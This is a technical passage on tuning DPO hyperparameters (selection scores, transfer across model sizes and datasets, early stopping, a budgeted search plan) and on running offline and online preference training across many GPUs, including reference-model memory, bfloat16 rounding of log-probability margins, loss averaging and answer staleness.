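A published recipe may not work well for a new model or dataset, so most projects need at least a small search of their own. Compute limits how many runs that search can include. In *Tulu 3* (2024), one DPO run took about 80 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 1,200 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A developer with enough compute for eight such runs has to decide which settings to try, how long to train with each, and which score to use to pick the best.

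Mahadik's study has the most direct evidence on all three questions. It covers Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained with standard DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from the open Dolci dataset. One pass over the data took 2,031 updates. All five sizes were trained at the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Extra settings bring the total to between 10 and 18 per size.

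The study evaluated its results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares free-form answers. The other seven are static benchmarks, such as GSM8K, which have fixed answers or rules for checking responses. The study used 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, including smaller sets of runs on Llama models and on UltraFeedback. Evaluation took 29% of that total.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. On this rating scale, a gap of d points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best setting should win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73% win rate. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst one ended about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose two in three comparisons with it. Each setting had only one training seed, so luck probably exaggerates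 the gap between best and worst, but a bad setting can clearly lower the rating by more than DPO raises it.

### Which score to select by

Mahadik compares selection scores using rank correlation and regret. Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same settings. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. With nine settings, unrelated orders give a value beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty, so a moderate correlation from a single grid is weak evidence.

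Regret measures the cost of a choice:

regret = (best score − chosen score) / (best score − worst score)

If the best setting in a grid scores 1.2, the worst −0.8 and the chosen one 0.2, the regret is 0.5, because the chosen score is halfway between the best and the worst. Each setting's score is an average over several benchmarks, after each benchmark's scores are converted to standard deviations from their mean across the settings. Regret is relative to the grid, so a regret of 1, which means the worst setting was chosen, may be a serious loss in a wide grid but a minor one in a narrow grid.

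Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. If scores were evenly spread, picking a setting at random would give about 0.5. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

The dependence of the DPO loss on β explains only part of this. When Mahadik compared learning rates within each β, the correlation between low loss and the eleven-benchmark average still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across sizes. The share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly, which does not depend on the scale of β, predicted the average almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes, but its correlation with the average was between −0.40 and 0.11 at the other three.

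The table shows rank correlations for each model size.

| Parameters | Low validation loss and chat benchmarks | Chat benchmarks with each other | Static benchmarks with each other | Chat rankings from two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.19 | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
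| 14 billion | 0.47 | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

Mostly the same settings score well across chat benchmarks, and across the two judges with more than 0.6 billion parameters. This makes the choice of settings less dependent on any one benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the chosen model is better, because judges can share a bias. Static benchmarks disagree about which settings are best, which is partly expected because they test different skills, and the best setting for one skill may be a poor one for another.

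The best learning rate also differs between the chat and static benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the chat average was highest at 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the static average at 4 × 10⁻⁶. A developer therefore has to decide what the model is for before starting the search. For a general assistant, the study supports selecting on the average of several chat benchmarks and checking the static ones for losses. Relying on one chat benchmark is risky because its ranking of the settings may not match the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2's ranking correlated negatively with those of the other three chat benchmarks (−0.42 to −0.17), whose average correlation with each other was 0.92.

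Validation loss was a somewhat better guide to benchmark scores in an earlier set of searches in the same study, where an algorithm minimised the loss over a wider range of settings. Low loss had an average correlation of 0.67 with the static benchmarks, but its correlation with the chat benchmarks was still only 0.16. These runs started from differently trained SFT models, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Validation loss is still used for selection. For example, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* used it to choose its final checkpoints.

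### Transfer between model sizes

Tuning on a small model and reusing the settings on a large one would save most of the compute. In Mahadik's grids, this worked for some pairs of sizes and failed badly for others. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared settings had a correlation of 0.70 between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models. Correlations among the three larger models ranged from 0.48 to 0.82, but every correlation between the two groups was negative.

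The regret from copying the best setting, measured on all eleven benchmarks, did not depend simply on the difference in size:

| Tuned at | Used at | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 0.997 |
| 0.6 billion | 8 billion | 0.29 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 0.78 |
| 14 billion | 4 billion | 0.25 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 0.03 |

For the Qwen3 models, the learning rate with the best eleven-benchmark average rose from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at the smallest size to 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7 billion parameters, then fell steadily to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 14 billion. A rate tuned on a small Qwen3 model is therefore likely to be too high for a large one. This pattern comes from one model family. The Llama runs cover only three models from two releases, and at the two larger sizes their rankings disagreed with those of the nearest Qwen3 model.

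Online training has a similar problem. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched for GRPO settings on small models before training larger ones. Learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look good at 0.5 billion parameters but overfit at 7 billion. The rankings of five test settings at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.90, but two unrelated rankings of five items would correlate at least that strongly about one time in 24.

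The best settings depend on more than model size. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a DPO learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for its Think model, which is the same size but writes out its reasoning before answering. The two models use the same β but have different starting checkpoints and preference data.

### Transfer between datasets

Mahadik repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. For each dataset, the table shows the setting with the best average across the eleven benchmarks and the regret from using that setting on the other dataset.

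| Parameters | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
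| 14 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the two largest sizes, the best setting on each dataset was the worst of the nine on the other.

The length of training may explain much of this reversal. UltraFeedback has 60,000 training pairs, so one pass takes 469 updates. The best 8-billion-parameter run on UltraFeedback used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁶ over 2,031 updates on the other dataset. With the study's schedule, the learning rates of all updates sum to about 0.001 in both runs, so the two could move the weights by similar amounts. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why the best β also changed. Training on equal numbers of pairs from each dataset would test the explanation. Until then, when copying a learning rate to a much smaller dataset, it is worth at least trying a higher one.

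### How early a poor run shows

Instead of borrowing settings, one can start several runs on the target model and abandon the weak ones. After 600 updates, or about 30% of training, the rankings on the eleven-benchmark average already resembled the final ones, with correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, picking the leading run at that point gave zero regret, whereas copying the setting from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave almost the maximum regret. On UltraFeedback, the chat rankings at 30% of training correlated with the final ones at 0.65 to 0.85.

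Dropping settings earlier is less safe. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the chat ranking of settings after 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, rising to 0.72 after 30%. Even 30% can be too early to pick the single best setting. On Llama 3.2 1B, the setting that finished best did not lead until update 1,400.

These early scores come from runs whose learning rate followed the full-length schedule. At update 600, the rate was still 78% of its peak, and the sum of the learning rates up to that point was about 45% of the full run's total. The study gives no evidence that rankings from separate runs whose rate decays to zero within 600 updates would carry over to full-length runs.

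### Search algorithms

Mahadik also compared random search with four algorithms that use earlier results to decide what to run next. Testing them on real runs would have been too expensive, so Mahadik fitted four models to the logged scores and ran the algorithms on those models. The table shows each algorithm's gain over random search in average chat score. Random search scored between 0.95 and 1.22. A gain counts as clear if its 95% interval excludes zero.

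| Algorithm | How it spends the budget | Gain over random search | Fitted models with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | Proposes settings that resemble good completed runs more than bad ones | 0.04–0.09 | 3 of 4 |
| CQR | Predicts a range of scores for untried settings and proposes from those | 0.08–0.16 | 4 of 4 |
| ASHA | Starts many runs and stops about half at updates 400, 800 and 1,600 | 0.01–0.08 | 2 of 4 |
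| BOHB | Combines model-based proposals with early stopping | 0.03–0.10 | 3 of 4 |

CQR was the most consistent algorithm, but its advantage varied with model size. Under one of the fitted models, its gain was 0.20 at 8 billion parameters, while at 1.7 billion no algorithm clearly beat random search.

The searches behind these results ran two runs at a time for eight times the duration of a full run, which is about 16 full runs of compute. With about two full runs of compute, no algorithm beat random search, because the budget generally ran out before the algorithms could use earlier results to choose new settings. A budget of eight full runs falls between these two. CQR would spend five of the eight training random settings to completion, leaving three settings to choose based on the results. The budgets also exclude evaluation, which favours ASHA and BOHB because they need scores at intermediate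 checkpoints.

For the learning rate alone, there is a cheaper search. *TipSweep*, the method in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, works in three steps:

1. Freeze the whole model except its last transformer block, and train that block at several learning rates.
2. Take the rate with the lowest training loss.
3. Divide it by the number of blocks if the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, or by the square root of that number if it updates 16-bit weights directly.

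For a model with 32 blocks and 32-bit weights, a best learning rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the last block becomes 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the full model. In a supervised fine-tuning test at 6.7 billion parameters, trying five rates this way took about half the GPU-hours of one full run. The scaling rule also held approximately for DPO on models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. However, a low DPO training loss does not guarantee good answers, and the method does not help choose β. It is best used to decide where to centre a grid.

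### A plan for eight full runs

The plan below is for standard DPO on a model with about 8 billion parameters. It combines Mahadik's findings with inferences from them, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Training | Cost in full runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 9 settings to 30% | 2.7 | Joint search and the 30% mark come from the study; the spacing is inference |
| Wider range | 3 more settings to 30% | 0.9 | Extending past an edge is the study's advice; the number is inference |
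| Early cut | Best 3 settings from 30% to the end | 2.1 | Early ranking comes from the study; keeping three is inference |
| Repeat seeds | Best 2 settings again with a new seed | 2.0 | Inference |
| Reserve | Failed jobs | 0.3 | Inference |

A reasonable first grid combines three learning rates (4 × 10⁻⁷, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶) with three values of β (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1). The learning rates cover the range of the study's best settings at 8 billion parameters, across both datasets and both groups of benchmarks. The β values suit only standard DPO, because the study tested no other loss and a length-normalised loss needs β on a different scale.

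Pan and colleagues reduced the number of runs by searching in two stages. They first tried seven values of β at one learning rate, then tried the best two at four more learning rates. This takes 15 runs instead of the 35 needed for a full grid, but the first stage can discard a β that would have performed best at another learning rate.

All nine runs should use the full-length schedule and stop 30% of the way through. The developer should save the optimiser's state as well as the weights, so that the runs selected to continue can resume where they stopped. Chen and colleagues found that reusing checkpoints contributed more to their search than early stopping or the small model did.

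If the best setting so far is at the edge of the grid, the true optimum may lie outside it. For example, if the best setting is a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ with β = 0.01, the three extra runs could test a learning rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, a β of 0.003, and both changes together. If the best setting is in the middle of the grid, the extra runs can fill the gaps around it.

The study's own grids show why this step is worthwhile. On Dolci, the best β on the eleven-benchmark average was 0.01 at every size, the lowest value in the grid. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was always 4 × 10⁻⁶, the highest value in the grid. Mahadik therefore warns against assuming that these values are optimal or using them as defaults for other datasets.

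For the early cut, the developer ranks the twelve settings by their average score on at least three chat benchmarks and keeps the top three. Keeping three allows for the weaker correlation between early and final scores in larger models. If all twelve score below the SFT model, revisiting the data or trying much lower learning rates makes more sense than finishing three bad runs.

Some differences between finished runs will be luck, so it helps to repeat runs with different seeds. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two KTO runs with identical settings scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions involving four events, while two SimPO runs had the same overall score as each other. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the fine-tuning seed moved scores about twice as much as choosing a different set of 1,000 test questions would. But an effect can be much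 larger than seed noise, as in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where the gains were 10 to 15 times their standard deviation across three seeds.

With two seeds per finalist, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is about as large as the standard deviation of a single run. In Li's comparison of 20 losses, DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With that much noise, a gap of less than about 4.6 points, twice the standard deviation, would not reliably show which finalist is better.

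Settings are also better compared by their average score across seeds than by their best run. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes training the best setting with five seeds and keeping the best result, a practice it attributes to Tülu 3. This is a sensible way to pick a model for release, but the best run's score overstates how good the setting is. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of five runs scores on average 1.2 standard deviations above the setting's mean.

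**Final evaluation.** The best settings in a search score well partly because they suit the prompts used to select them, so the final comparison needs new prompts. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, selected their DPO settings on one group of benchmark questions and reported results on another. The final comparison should also include the SFT model, a second judge, and static benchmarks for any skill the model must not lose. If the two judges prefer different finalists, Mahadik recommends human assessment before any consequential deployment.

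Evaluation adds little compute at this size. The 8-billion-parameter runs on Dolci took about 105 GPU-hours each, and evaluating one checkpoint with both judges took about 3. Scoring the 17 planned checkpoints would take roughly 50 GPU-hours, on top of 840 for training.

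## Running an offline job across many accelerators

An offline run generates no text, so it can use much the same distributed software as supervised training. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) gave this as a main argument for offline methods in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, and reported that these methods used about 9% as much compute as PPO.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 samples. For PPO, they gave eight nodes to the model being trained, two to the value model, and one each to the reward and reference models. Each node had eight A100 GPUs, and the four models exchanged data over HTTP throughout training. The offline runs used four nodes. The table shows the GPU time and GPT-4's average score, out of ten, on two sets of questions.

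| Method | A100-hours | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 27.5 | 6.05 |
| Reward weighting | 64 | 5.62 |
| Conditioning | 65 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 730 | 7.02 |

The three offline methods are filtering, reward weighting and conditioning, not DPO. Filtering trains only on answers with above-average rewards, and reward weighting gives high-reward answers more weight in the loss. Conditioning, the only one of the three that matched PPO, puts each answer's reward in the prompt so that developers can later ask for a high-scoring answer.

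*Tulu 3* reports that a DPO run took about 4 hours on one node and a PPO run about 28 hours on two, so DPO used roughly 7% of the node-hours. PPO's average scores were similar but slightly lower.

The exact percentage depends on how efficiently the PPO software runs. Hu and colleagues had not fully optimised theirs and did not try generating answers asynchronously, which might have narrowed the gap. They also expected offline training to be more stable because its losses resemble the SFT loss, but they report no repeated runs or sweeps over settings. Their study therefore supports the claim that offline training is simpler much more directly than the claim that it is more stable.

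### Dividing a DPO job over devices

In data parallelism, every device holds a full copy of the model and processes different preference pairs, and the devices average their gradients. Larger models need sharding, in which each device stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state and fetches other slices when it needs them. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across devices, and pipeline parallelism gives each device different layers. All of these methods work for DPO as long as the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair reach the same loss calculation.

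The main addition is the reference model. Suppose a developer trains all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with AdamW, using bfloat16 (a 16-bit number format) for the weights and gradients. The optimiser also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and two 32-bit averages. The weights, gradients and optimiser data together take 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, and a frozen bfloat16 reference model adds 16 GB. The table shows the memory each device needs in an eight-device job, excluding activations (the intermediate results kept for the backward pass).

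| Arrangement | Trained model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies of both on every device | 128 GB | 16 GB |
| Trained model sharded, reference copied | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Both sharded | 16 GB | 2 GB |
| Trained model sharded, reference log-probabilities stored | 16 GB | 0 |

Full copies would not fit on an 80 GB GPU, but the duplication can go unnoticed when the model is small. In the forum thread *Running DPOTrainer with custom gpu management*, a developer with four GPUs worked out that the default set-up, without sharding, would load eight copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

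Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats the estimate that storing reference log-probabilities halves peak memory. This is plausible for the second arrangement, but if both models are sharded, the saving is only about 11% of the memory in the table.

Logits can take more memory than the reference model. TRL is Hugging Face's library for preference training, and the defaults in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation are 8 pairs per device and at most 1,024 tokens per sequence. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one 32-bit copy of the logits for a full batch takes 8.4 GB. Developers have several ways to reduce this and other memory use:

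- **Fused kernels.** These avoid holding all the logits in memory at once. Hugging Face says that one such set, Liger, cuts memory use by 60%.
- **Separate forward passes.** The usual implementation joins the chosen and rejected responses into one double-sized batch. The Tülu 3 team scored them separately and also stored the reference log-probabilities. In a test on Llama 3.1, the training losses were nearly identical to those of the usual implementation.
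- **Recomputed activations.** Software can discard activations and calculate them again when it needs them. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that doing this for every block cut peak memory by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. Their test was in pretraining.
- **Sampling the calculation.** *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) reports 1.4 times faster training and lower peak memory from computing only a random part of each DPO step. Mean accuracy fell slightly.

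### A live reference model or stored log-probabilities

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes DPO as similar to SFT "but not free". A forward and backward pass together take about three times as much compute as a forward pass alone. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute per token, the trained model uses three units and the reference model, which runs only the forward pass, uses one. A preference pair contains two responses, so it takes about 2.7 times as much compute as SFT on a single response of the same length.

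Storing the reference log-probabilities saves no computation in a single pass over the data, because the reference model must still score every response once. Over three passes, it cuts computation from 12 units per token to 10. It saves more in a search over β or the learning rate, because every run that starts from the same SFT model can reuse the scores. The data mix for Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs, so storing two 32-bit numbers per pair takes about 2 MB.

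However, stored scores are valid only for the exact text the reference model scored, so a developer who changes the chat template, the tokeniser or the maximum length has to compute them again. In TRL, stored scores are also incompatible with streaming datasets, with a reference model that changes during training, and with the Liger kernels. TRL users whose main problem is the memory used by the logits may therefore do better to run a sharded reference model during training and use Liger.

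LoRA usually makes this choice matter less for memory. If training starts from the base model, that model with its adapters switched off can serve as the reference model, so no second copy is needed.

An older page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests loading the reference model in 8-bit precision, which also saves memory. The trained and reference models then differ slightly before training begins, so the initial margins are no longer zero. For a fixed dataset, storing the reference model's full-precision scores saves more memory and avoids this error.

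### How bfloat16 can distort the margin

Bfloat16 covers a wide range of values but has only two to three significant decimal digits. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the spacing between neighbouring values as about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 0.125 between 16 and 32. The spacing doubles at each power of two, so it is 2 between 256 and 512. A 300-token response that averages −1 nat per token has a summed log-probability of −300, whose magnitude is in this range.

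The table shows what can happen if software rounds the four sums to bfloat16 before subtracting them.

| | Exact value | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, trained model | −300.8 | −300 |
| Chosen, reference model | −301.2 | −302 |
| Rejected, trained model | −321.2 | −322 |
| Rejected, reference model | −320.9 | −320 |
| Margin Δ | 0.7 | 4 |

At β = 0.1, the rounding raises the modelled probability of the recorded preference from 52% to 60% and cuts the pair's weight by 17%. The damage is greater in IPO with a target of 5, where the remaining distance to the target falls from 4.3 to 1. Rounding can also hide real progress, because a log-probability can change by almost 2 nats and still round to the same value.

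If the four rounding errors are independent, the margin's error has a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats. Averaging over many pairs partly cancels this error, but it can still be much larger than the small margins at the start of a run. Rounding errors are much larger for long responses. For example, a 10,000-token response with a summed log-probability of −5,000 falls in a range where representable values are 32 apart.

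Adding up the token log-probabilities in bfloat16 would be even worse than rounding the finished sum. At −0.5 per token, the running total would get stuck at −128, because the next value bfloat16 can represent is −129 and −128.5 rounds back to −128. GPU libraries normally add in 32-bit precision (float32), so rounding the finished sum is the more likely mistake. Float32 values between 256 and 512 are only about 0.00003 apart.

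Common libraries use float32 at different points:

- **Log-probabilities.** NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* converts the logits to float32 before calculating log-probabilities. This prevents further rounding but cannot restore digits already lost in bfloat16 logits.
- **Weights.** TRL loads float32 weights by default when a developer passes a model's name, and then uses bfloat16 for much of the calculation. A developer who passes a loaded model has to check its precision, because Hugging Face's model loader now takes the precision from the model's configuration.
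- **Optimiser.** Tao and colleagues' software keeps the main weights, gradients and optimiser averages in float32, and derives the lower-precision weights from them.

Weight precision matters a great deal at DPO's low learning rates. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so with ordinary rounding and no float32 copy of the weights, an AdamW step of 10⁻⁶ leaves a weight of that size unchanged. Such a step could change only weights smaller than about 0.0005, and the loss would stay near 0.69, as if the learning rate were too low.

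verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a guide to a training library, describes a case from online training in which the logs showed an average probability ratio consistently below 1 at the first step, with all the clipping at the lower limit. The cause was a precision mismatch. The software had stored intermediate values in bfloat16 instead of float32, and the trainer later used them to recompute log-probabilities. Keeping the stored values in float32 removes this rounding. A similar mismatch can occur in a DPO job if reference scores are stored in bfloat16 and compared with float32 scores from the trained model.

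Precision can also affect gradients. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, compared the gradients of sequence log-probabilities, which also make up DPO's gradient. For one set of samples from Qwen3-8B, a measure based on squared gradients was more than ten times too large in bfloat16 for 0.6–0.8% of sequences. Another set had no such cases, and neither did OLMo-2-7B. Using float32 for the lower half of the backward pass removed most of the error in the four sequences they examined. A spike in a DPO run's gradient norm could have the same cause, although Lu and Ni did not train with DPO.

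Direct evidence for DPO is scarce. In the run log *TRL/Original DPO*, a developer found that the original implementation, with float32 and two models, did much better than TRL with LoRA and bfloat16. The two setups differed in software, precision and number of trained weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports controlled tests of online training in which float16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, greatly reduced the training–inference mismatch. No comparable DPO study seems to exist. But Fuadi and colleagues could not use float16 for one 8-billion-parameter model because its activations exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504.

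### What changes with the number of devices

The batch size, or number of preference pairs per update, is the first thing to check. It equals the per-device batch size times the number of devices times the number of gradient accumulation steps. With TRL's defaults, one GPU gives a batch size of 8 and 64 GPUs give 512. At the same learning rate, the 64-GPU run makes far fewer updates per pass through the data. A developer who changes the number of devices should adjust the accumulation steps to keep the batch size fixed.

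Even with a fixed batch size, a model can perform worse if the software averages the loss incorrectly. The Tülu 3 team noticed that SFT models trained with their own code performed worse than models trained in other settings, and traced much of the gap to software that averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages.

Suppose one device has 100 response tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The correct average over all tokens is 1.1, but averaging the two device averages gives 1.5, because each token on the first device gets nine times the weight of a token on the second. The team switched to summing the loss over tokens, which also required a new learning rate. Another fix is to divide by the total number of tokens across all devices, which TRL does by default.

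Standard DPO avoids this error if every device has the same number of pairs, because each pair contributes one loss. LN-DPO does too, since it divides by length within each response. But the error can return when a developer adds a likelihood term that averages over tokens, or when the last batch is uneven.

Some methods also estimate a quantity from the batch, such as KTO's baseline or β-DPO's batch-level β. These estimates can change with the number of devices if each device uses only its own examples. An average over 8 independent examples has about 2.8 times the random error of an average over 64. Hugging Face gives a related warning about AOT, a loss that compares sorted scores across a batch, and says larger batches per GPU help. Where the method allows it, the devices should share their values before calculating the estimate. Accumulating gradients doesn't solve the problem, because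 each batch has already used its own estimate when the gradients are combined.

Padding and truncation need separate checks. Software normally pads each sequence in a batch to the length of the longest one. It can instead join the sequences end to end, but Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* warns that this may let one example contaminate another without FlashAttention 2 or 3.

TRL's length limit covers the prompt and response together and keeps the start of the text. If a prompt alone fills the limit of 1,024 tokens, nothing remains of either response. The pair then has a margin of zero throughout training, and the model learns nothing from it. Filtering out such prompts or raising the limit fixes this.

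Even correct padding may change a model's logits. In the forum thread *Why do the value of logits change*, developers report that a model's logits for the same prompt changed when they padded it or put it in a larger batch. Different batch shapes can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded.

Lu and Ni measured the effect of such changes on Qwen3-8B. Switching kernels (the low-level GPU routines) or splitting the model over two or four devices produced a KL divergence of 0.17–0.22 nats per sequence, while repeating a run with the same kernels gave identical results. If the differences are roughly normal, a response's log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats. Stored reference scores are therefore best computed with the same software and device layout as the training run.

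Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is easier to remove. If left on, it would give the trained and reference models different log-probabilities even with identical weights. The Tülu 3 team disabled it in reward-model and RL training for a similar reason, and TRL disables it by default in DPO.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the same DPO recipe on different numbers of devices at a fixed total batch size. The calculations above show how results can differ, but not how much the differences affect the final model.

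### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. With 128 experts and four per token, each token uses about 3% of the experts, but the devices must store them all. Keeping the reference model loaded during training therefore takes a lot of memory for relatively little computation, which strengthens the case for storing its scores instead.

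Tao and colleagues point out that a batch size tuned for pretraining may not fit in DPO, because each example becomes two sequences. The model also processes the shared prompt twice unless the software prevents it. With a 1,500-token prompt and two 250-token responses, it processes 3,500 tokens, but only 500 count towards the loss. The prompt tokens, and any padding, still go through the experts and may have to travel between devices. Tao and colleagues describe how their system could support DPO, but they did not run it.

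Rounding can change which experts process a token. Lu and Ni found that bfloat16 and float32 versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed on 12% of routing decisions. When Fuadi and colleagues ran the same mixture-of-experts model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, the two runs chose the same first-layer experts 99.5% of the time when both used bfloat16, but only 92.9% after the AMD run switched to float32. Computing the reference model's log-probabilities at higher precision than the trained model's could therefore make the log-ratios less accurate, so both models should use the same precision.

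Routing may also make a response's log-probability depend on which other responses share its batch, because some systems limit how many tokens an expert accepts and drop the excess. TRL also adds a small loss that encourages even use of the experts, with a default weight of 0.001, so the total loss should start slightly above 0.693.

### Checks before a full run

These checks take a few batches and can catch most of the errors above.

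| Check | Expected result | Possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO loss before the first update | 0.693 | Wrong reference model, or an extra loss term |
| Largest absolute margin in that batch | Zero, or within rounding noise | Dropout, or different precision, truncation or templates |
| Stored reference scores against live ones for 100 pairs | Equal within rounding noise | Outdated scores, changed data order, or storage in bfloat16 |
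| Response tokens left after truncation | Some in both responses of every pair | Length limit too short |
| One response scored alone and in a padded batch | Nearly the same log-probability | Faulty masking or contamination between examples |
| The same full batch on one device and on all of them | Nearly the same loss and gradient norm | Wrong averaging, or estimates made on each device |
| Float32 weights after a few updates at the full learning rate | Most have changed | Low-precision weights, or frozen layers |
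| Stopping and resuming from a checkpoint | Loss and learning rate continue as before | Missing optimiser state, or a changed batch size |

The first two checks assume that the trained and reference models start out identical. Other loss functions start at different values, such as 25 for IPO with τ = 0.1.

The loss alone is a weak test for margin errors. At β = 0.1, random errors of 1.2 nats would raise the average loss by less than 0.002, because positive and negative errors nearly cancel. The largest absolute margin shows such errors much more clearly.

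TRL's default logging can hide the starting value because it reports an average over ten updates and does not log the first one separately. A developer should therefore turn on first-step logging or evaluate the model before training. TRL also filters invalid numbers out of the logged loss by default, and turning that filter off for the test makes a numerical failure visible.

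## Running online RLHF across many accelerators

Online RLHF adds a text-generation job to the training job and passes data and weights between the two throughout the run. This creates two problems that an offline run doesn't have. Answers can come from an outdated version of the model, and the generation and training software can compute different probabilities for the same answer even when both use the same weights.

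### Generation, scoring, training and weight transfer

Each round of training has four stages, often on different GPUs:

1. Generation software such as vLLM or SGLang samples answers from the model.
2. A reward model scores the answers, or a program checks them.
3. Training software such as FSDP or Megatron computes log-probabilities and advantages, and updates the weights.
4. The system copies the new weights to every machine that generates text.

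Generation is usually the slowest stage. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which it took about 80% of the time in each round. One very long answer can delay a whole batch and leave the training GPUs idle.

An asynchronous system avoids much of this waiting by generating new answers while it trains on earlier ones. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs generation, scoring and training as separate services connected by a data queue. If the value model crashes, it can restart alone, but if the trained model or the generation service fails, the system must restart from the last valid checkpoint. The table shows the paper's timings for Qwen3-4B on 16 GPUs.

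| Arrangement | Oldest weights allowed for generation | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and training take turns on the same GPUs | Current version | 225.9 |
| Separate GPUs | Current version | 201.0 |
| Separate GPUs | One version old | 128.6 |

Allowing answers to be one model version old cut the step time on separate GPUs by 36%, and all three arrangements reached the same reward level. A lag of one version is a mild test, though, and many systems allow more.

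### How answers become stale

An answer is stale if the model that generated it is older than the model being trained. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while a finished answer waits in the queue. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that different parts of one answer can come from different checkpoints.

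A strict limit on staleness may remove a disproportionate share of hard problems, because these tend to need long answers, which take longer to generate. In *DORA* (2026), answers that were one model version old were correct 55.6% of the time, against 58.9% for fresh ones, but they were also about 47% longer. The accuracy gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty, so stale answers can be as accurate as fresh ones. Whether it is safe to train on them also depends on how much the model has changed since it generated them.

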